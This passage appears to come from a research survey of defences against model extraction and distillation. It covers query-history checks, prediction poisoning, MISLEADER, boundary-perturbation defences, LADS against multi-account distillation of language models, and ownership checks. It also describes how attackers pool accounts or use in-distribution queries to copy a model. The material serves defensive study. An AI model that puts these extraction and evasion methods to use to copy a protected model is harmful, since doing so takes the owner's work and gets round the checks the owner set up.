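These results are hard to interpret because Thesia and Suthar don't define the attack success rate, and 84.9% matches none of the agreement figures they report for DiMEx on this dataset. They also tested only their own attack, on one dataset.

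The history check is also based on a mistaken expectation that ordinary customers' unrelated queries will have an average cosine of about zero. The average for independent queries is about −0.5, because a jump to an unusual image is usually followed by a jump back toward typical ones. DiMEx submits clusters of random variations on one image, and the same argument applies within each cluster, so it isn't clear why the attack would produce a positive average. Pictures from a car approaching a traffic sign might well produce one, since each picture continues the change from the one before.

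### Queries unlike the victim's data

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed a different approach, Adaptive Misinformation, in 2020. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), the service returns incorrect predictions for out-of-distribution queries, which don't resemble the victim's training data, and correct ones for in-distribution queries. A surrogate trained on irrelevant images would then learn a false boundary, and customers would notice no difference.

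How much this harms customers depends on how well the service recognises irrelevant queries. If a bank's filter mistakes 2% of genuine applications for irrelevant queries, 2,000 of every 100,000 applicants get a deliberately wrong decision. Shafran and colleagues' modified victim model gave false answers to at least 7% of real test photographs. A better filter would do less harm, but some genuine customers will always have unusual inputs.

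Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, question the assumption behind such defences that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution. Owners now train large models on large, varied public datasets, so fewer inputs are clearly out-of-distribution, and attackers can often collect similar data. E3's ImageNet photographs are an example of such data.

### Answers that misdirect training

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed Prediction Poisoning in 2019. According to Diao and colleagues, it changes the returned probabilities to distort the attacker's training gradient as much as possible. The defence doesn't need to recognise attack queries.

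Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of "repay" and a logistic regression surrogate gives 0.70. Each training step moves the surrogate's score in proportion to the difference, 0.20, so the score rises toward the bank's. If the bank returns 0.60 instead, the difference is −0.10 and the step lowers the surrogate's score, but a customer who only wants the decision still gets "repay".

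The owner can't see the surrogate, so it has to estimate which changes will do the most harm. The defence is also limited when the service returns only hard labels, because the owner can't mislead the attacker without giving customers wrong labels too. Juuti and colleagues consider defences that distort probabilities ineffective because their own attacks succeeded with labels alone.

The method is even harder to apply to a self-supervised encoder. Such a model learns from unlabelled data and turns each input into a representation, a long list of numbers (2,048 for one common image encoder). Customers train their own classifiers on these representations, so they use the model's answers as training data, just as attackers do. To poison only the attacker's training, the owner would have to anticipate each customer's task and labels.

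Dziedzic and colleagues tried adding random noise to the representations. The stolen encoder's performance fell by up to 10%, and legitimate users' performance fell by about 1% to 2%. Every legitimate user would bear that loss, and the attacker in this test did not try to correct for the noise.

### Training the service to be hard to copy

MISLEADER replaces the victim with models that the owner has trained to resist copying. During training, the owner plays both sides. A simulated attacker learns to copy the new model's answers to altered training images, which the owner has cropped, flipped or recoloured to stand in for attack queries. The owner then adjusts the new model to minimise

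(difference from the original victim on training images) − λ · (simulated attacker's error on altered images)

where λ sets how much weight copy resistance gets. The owner repeats this for three different network designs and averages their probabilities to answer each query.

Cheng and colleagues compared MISLEADER with their own reruns of earlier defences, using two data-free attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the reruns, Prediction Poisoning and random noise could move up to half of the total probability from some classes to others.

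| Defence | Service's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, probabilities (DFME) | Surrogate's accuracy, hard labels (DFMS-HL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| Random noise | 94.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 94.6% | 78.1% | 84.1% |
| MISLEADER | 95.5% | 40.7% | 71.0% |

Prediction Poisoning lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points for ordinary users and by 9 points for the surrogate trained on probabilities, but it barely affected the surrogate trained on hard labels. MISLEADER lowered both surrogates' accuracy much further, though the one trained on hard labels still reached 71%. MISLEADER also made the service slightly more accurate, probably because three averaged networks make fewer mistakes than one, but the owner has to run all three for every query.

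This table provides little evidence about attackers with in-distribution data. DFME and DFMS-HL both send synthetic images, so they fit the out-of-distribution assumption that MISLEADER was meant to drop. Cheng and colleagues also tested Knockoff Nets with images similar to the victim's training data. They report that MISLEADER beat other defences in this setting by more than 5% in many cases, a much smaller advantage than it had over Prediction Poisoning against DFME.

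Their theory doesn't settle the question either. For data-free attacks, they prove an upper limit on how much worse a surrogate can do on real inputs than on its own synthetic queries. The limit rises as the two kinds of input become less alike, but a higher limit doesn't mean the surrogate will do worse.

### Queries near the boundary

A service could also alter its answers only near its decision boundaries, where a wrong answer harms customers least. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) develops this idea for services that return a decision instead of a prediction. For example, a video app might predict how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video, then recommend the best mix within a fixed limit. The attacker sees the mix but not the predictions, and wants to recover the linear model that makes them. Classification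 is a special case in which the decision is the highest-scoring class.

When a query arrives, the defence finds the best decision and any neighbouring decision that would become best if the vector of predicted costs turned by an angle of at most ε. If there are no such neighbours, it returns the best decision. Otherwise it picks one of the candidates at random and stores the choice, so the same set of candidates always gets the same answer and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and taking a majority vote.

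The researchers prove that the average loss to users is at most

ε × (largest distance between two possible decisions) × (average length of the predicted cost vector)

They also prove a lower bound on the attacker's error that never falls as ε rises. The bound applies only to attackers who treat the altered answers as correct on essentially every input used to evaluate the surrogate, so it doesn't cover those who allow for some wrong answers.

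In a test with artificial data and no defence, three query policies recovered the model almost exactly within 3,000 queries. Setting the defence to ε = 0.0015 slowed these attacks without stopping them. All three had larger errors at 3,000 queries, but the errors were still shrinking as the budget grew. In the video test, querying near the boundary worked better than a single non-adaptive fit when the service altered few answers. With more altered answers, the boundary policy's error rose more sharply than the non-adaptive fit's, because an attacker who queries near the boundary collects more of the false answers.

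The defence is probably less effective for a two-class classifier. Every query near the boundary has the same two candidate labels, so a single random choice determines the answer to all of them. This effectively shifts the service's boundary slightly to one side, and an attacker can copy the shifted boundary, which is the one applied to customers.

### Similar queries from many accounts

Monitoring each client separately can miss an attack that uses many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic described. Diao and colleagues propose LADS, a defence against such attacks for models that generate text or images, which changes the random numbers the model uses to produce each response.

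The service sorts prompts into topics and sets the random numbers according to the topic and how many prompts the account has already sent on it. A single account gets new random numbers every time, so its responses vary just as they would without the defence. But two accounts that each send their third prompt about fractions get the same random numbers, so they tend to get similar responses. Someone who pools responses from several accounts has less varied training data than the number of responses suggests.

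The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that takes no prompts. If 50 accounts each request 20,000 images, they get a million images but only 20,000 different ones. The usual bound on the gap between a copy's error on its training data and on new data is then about seven times (√50) as large as it would be with a million different images. With prompts, the effect is strong only if the queries cover far fewer topics than there are accounts. These bounds only limit how large the gap can be, so they don't prove that a particular copy will do badly, though Diao and colleagues argue that they are tight apart from constant factors.

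They also trained smaller models on a large language model's answers. Nearby prompts shared random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for errors in sorting them. The figures show the share of test problems that the smaller models solved:

| Test and smaller model | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
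| School mathematics (GSM8K), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

With LADS, the smaller models still made 56% to 81% of the improvement they made with ordinary answers. That is a useful reduction for a defence that leaves each account's responses statistically unchanged. But LADS can't protect a deterministic classifier, because such a model uses no random numbers.

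### Queries that look like ordinary use

A service must give useful labels to customers' photographs, so it will also give them to an attacker who submits similar photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier protected by MISLEADER labelled 95.5% of test photographs correctly. An attacker with relevant photographs could expect similarly accurate labels, and Shafran and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on accurate hard labels is almost as good as one trained on full probabilities.

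These defences are therefore most useful against attackers who lack in-distribution data, because the defences make noise, altered images and unrelated photographs less effective as substitutes. They may also help against an attacker who has relevant data but wants a high-fidelity copy. That attacker eventually needs precise answers near the decision boundary, where the owner can alter them with little effect on customers.

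An owner can also make users do extra computation for each query without changing the answers. Dziedzic and colleagues describe a proof-of-work defence that requires users to solve a computational puzzle before they can read a prediction. The puzzle gets harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model than the owner expects from a legitimate customer. An attacker whose queries look ordinary still gets easy puzzles.

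Attackers who adapt to a defence can weaken many of the methods described here. Cheng et al. and Elmachtoub et al. largely leave such attackers to future work.

### Proving ownership afterwards

To prevent extraction, the owner must either tell attackers from customers or find answers that harm only attackers. An owner who instead looks for evidence in a suspected copy can avoid both problems and answer every query honestly.

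CITED, Shen and colleagues' method for graph neural networks, looks for this evidence in its signature, the set of nodes near the victim's boundary. To choose them, the owner ranks the graph's nodes by the victim's uncertainty about them, using the gap between its two highest class scores and the entropy of its probabilities. (The gap term in the printed formula is always zero, presumably because of a misprint.) The owner keeps the chosen nodes secret.

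The owner can check a suspect model by comparing its labels or embeddings (the internal representations that some services return) with the victim's. Watermarking instead trains a model to give prearranged answers to special inputs. An attacker who queries with ordinary data may never submit similar inputs, so the surrogate may not learn the watermark. A surrogate is more likely to copy the victim's behaviour on uncertain nodes, because they belong to the victim's normal task.

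A match is weaker evidence the more often an independently trained model would match just as well. Where CITED scored only 76%, such a model matched the signature better than a surrogate did about one time in four, which is too often to support an accusation. A surrogate that is accurate but not very faithful may also match poorly, because the signature is made up of the cases where two good models are most likely to differ.

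Dziedzic and colleagues found similar evidence in stolen encoders. They trained the victim so that its representations showed whether an image had been rotated by less or more than 180 degrees, which encoders are not ordinarily trained to do. A small classifier could read this information from stolen encoders more often than chance, while its accuracy on an independently trained encoder was around 50%. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the evidence grew stronger with more attack queries, as the measured difference rose from 0.07 after 10,000 queries to 0.11 after 50,000.

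Either kind of evidence is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can query it. Such evidence may help against a competitor who sells access to the copy, but not against someone who uses it privately to make adversarial examples.
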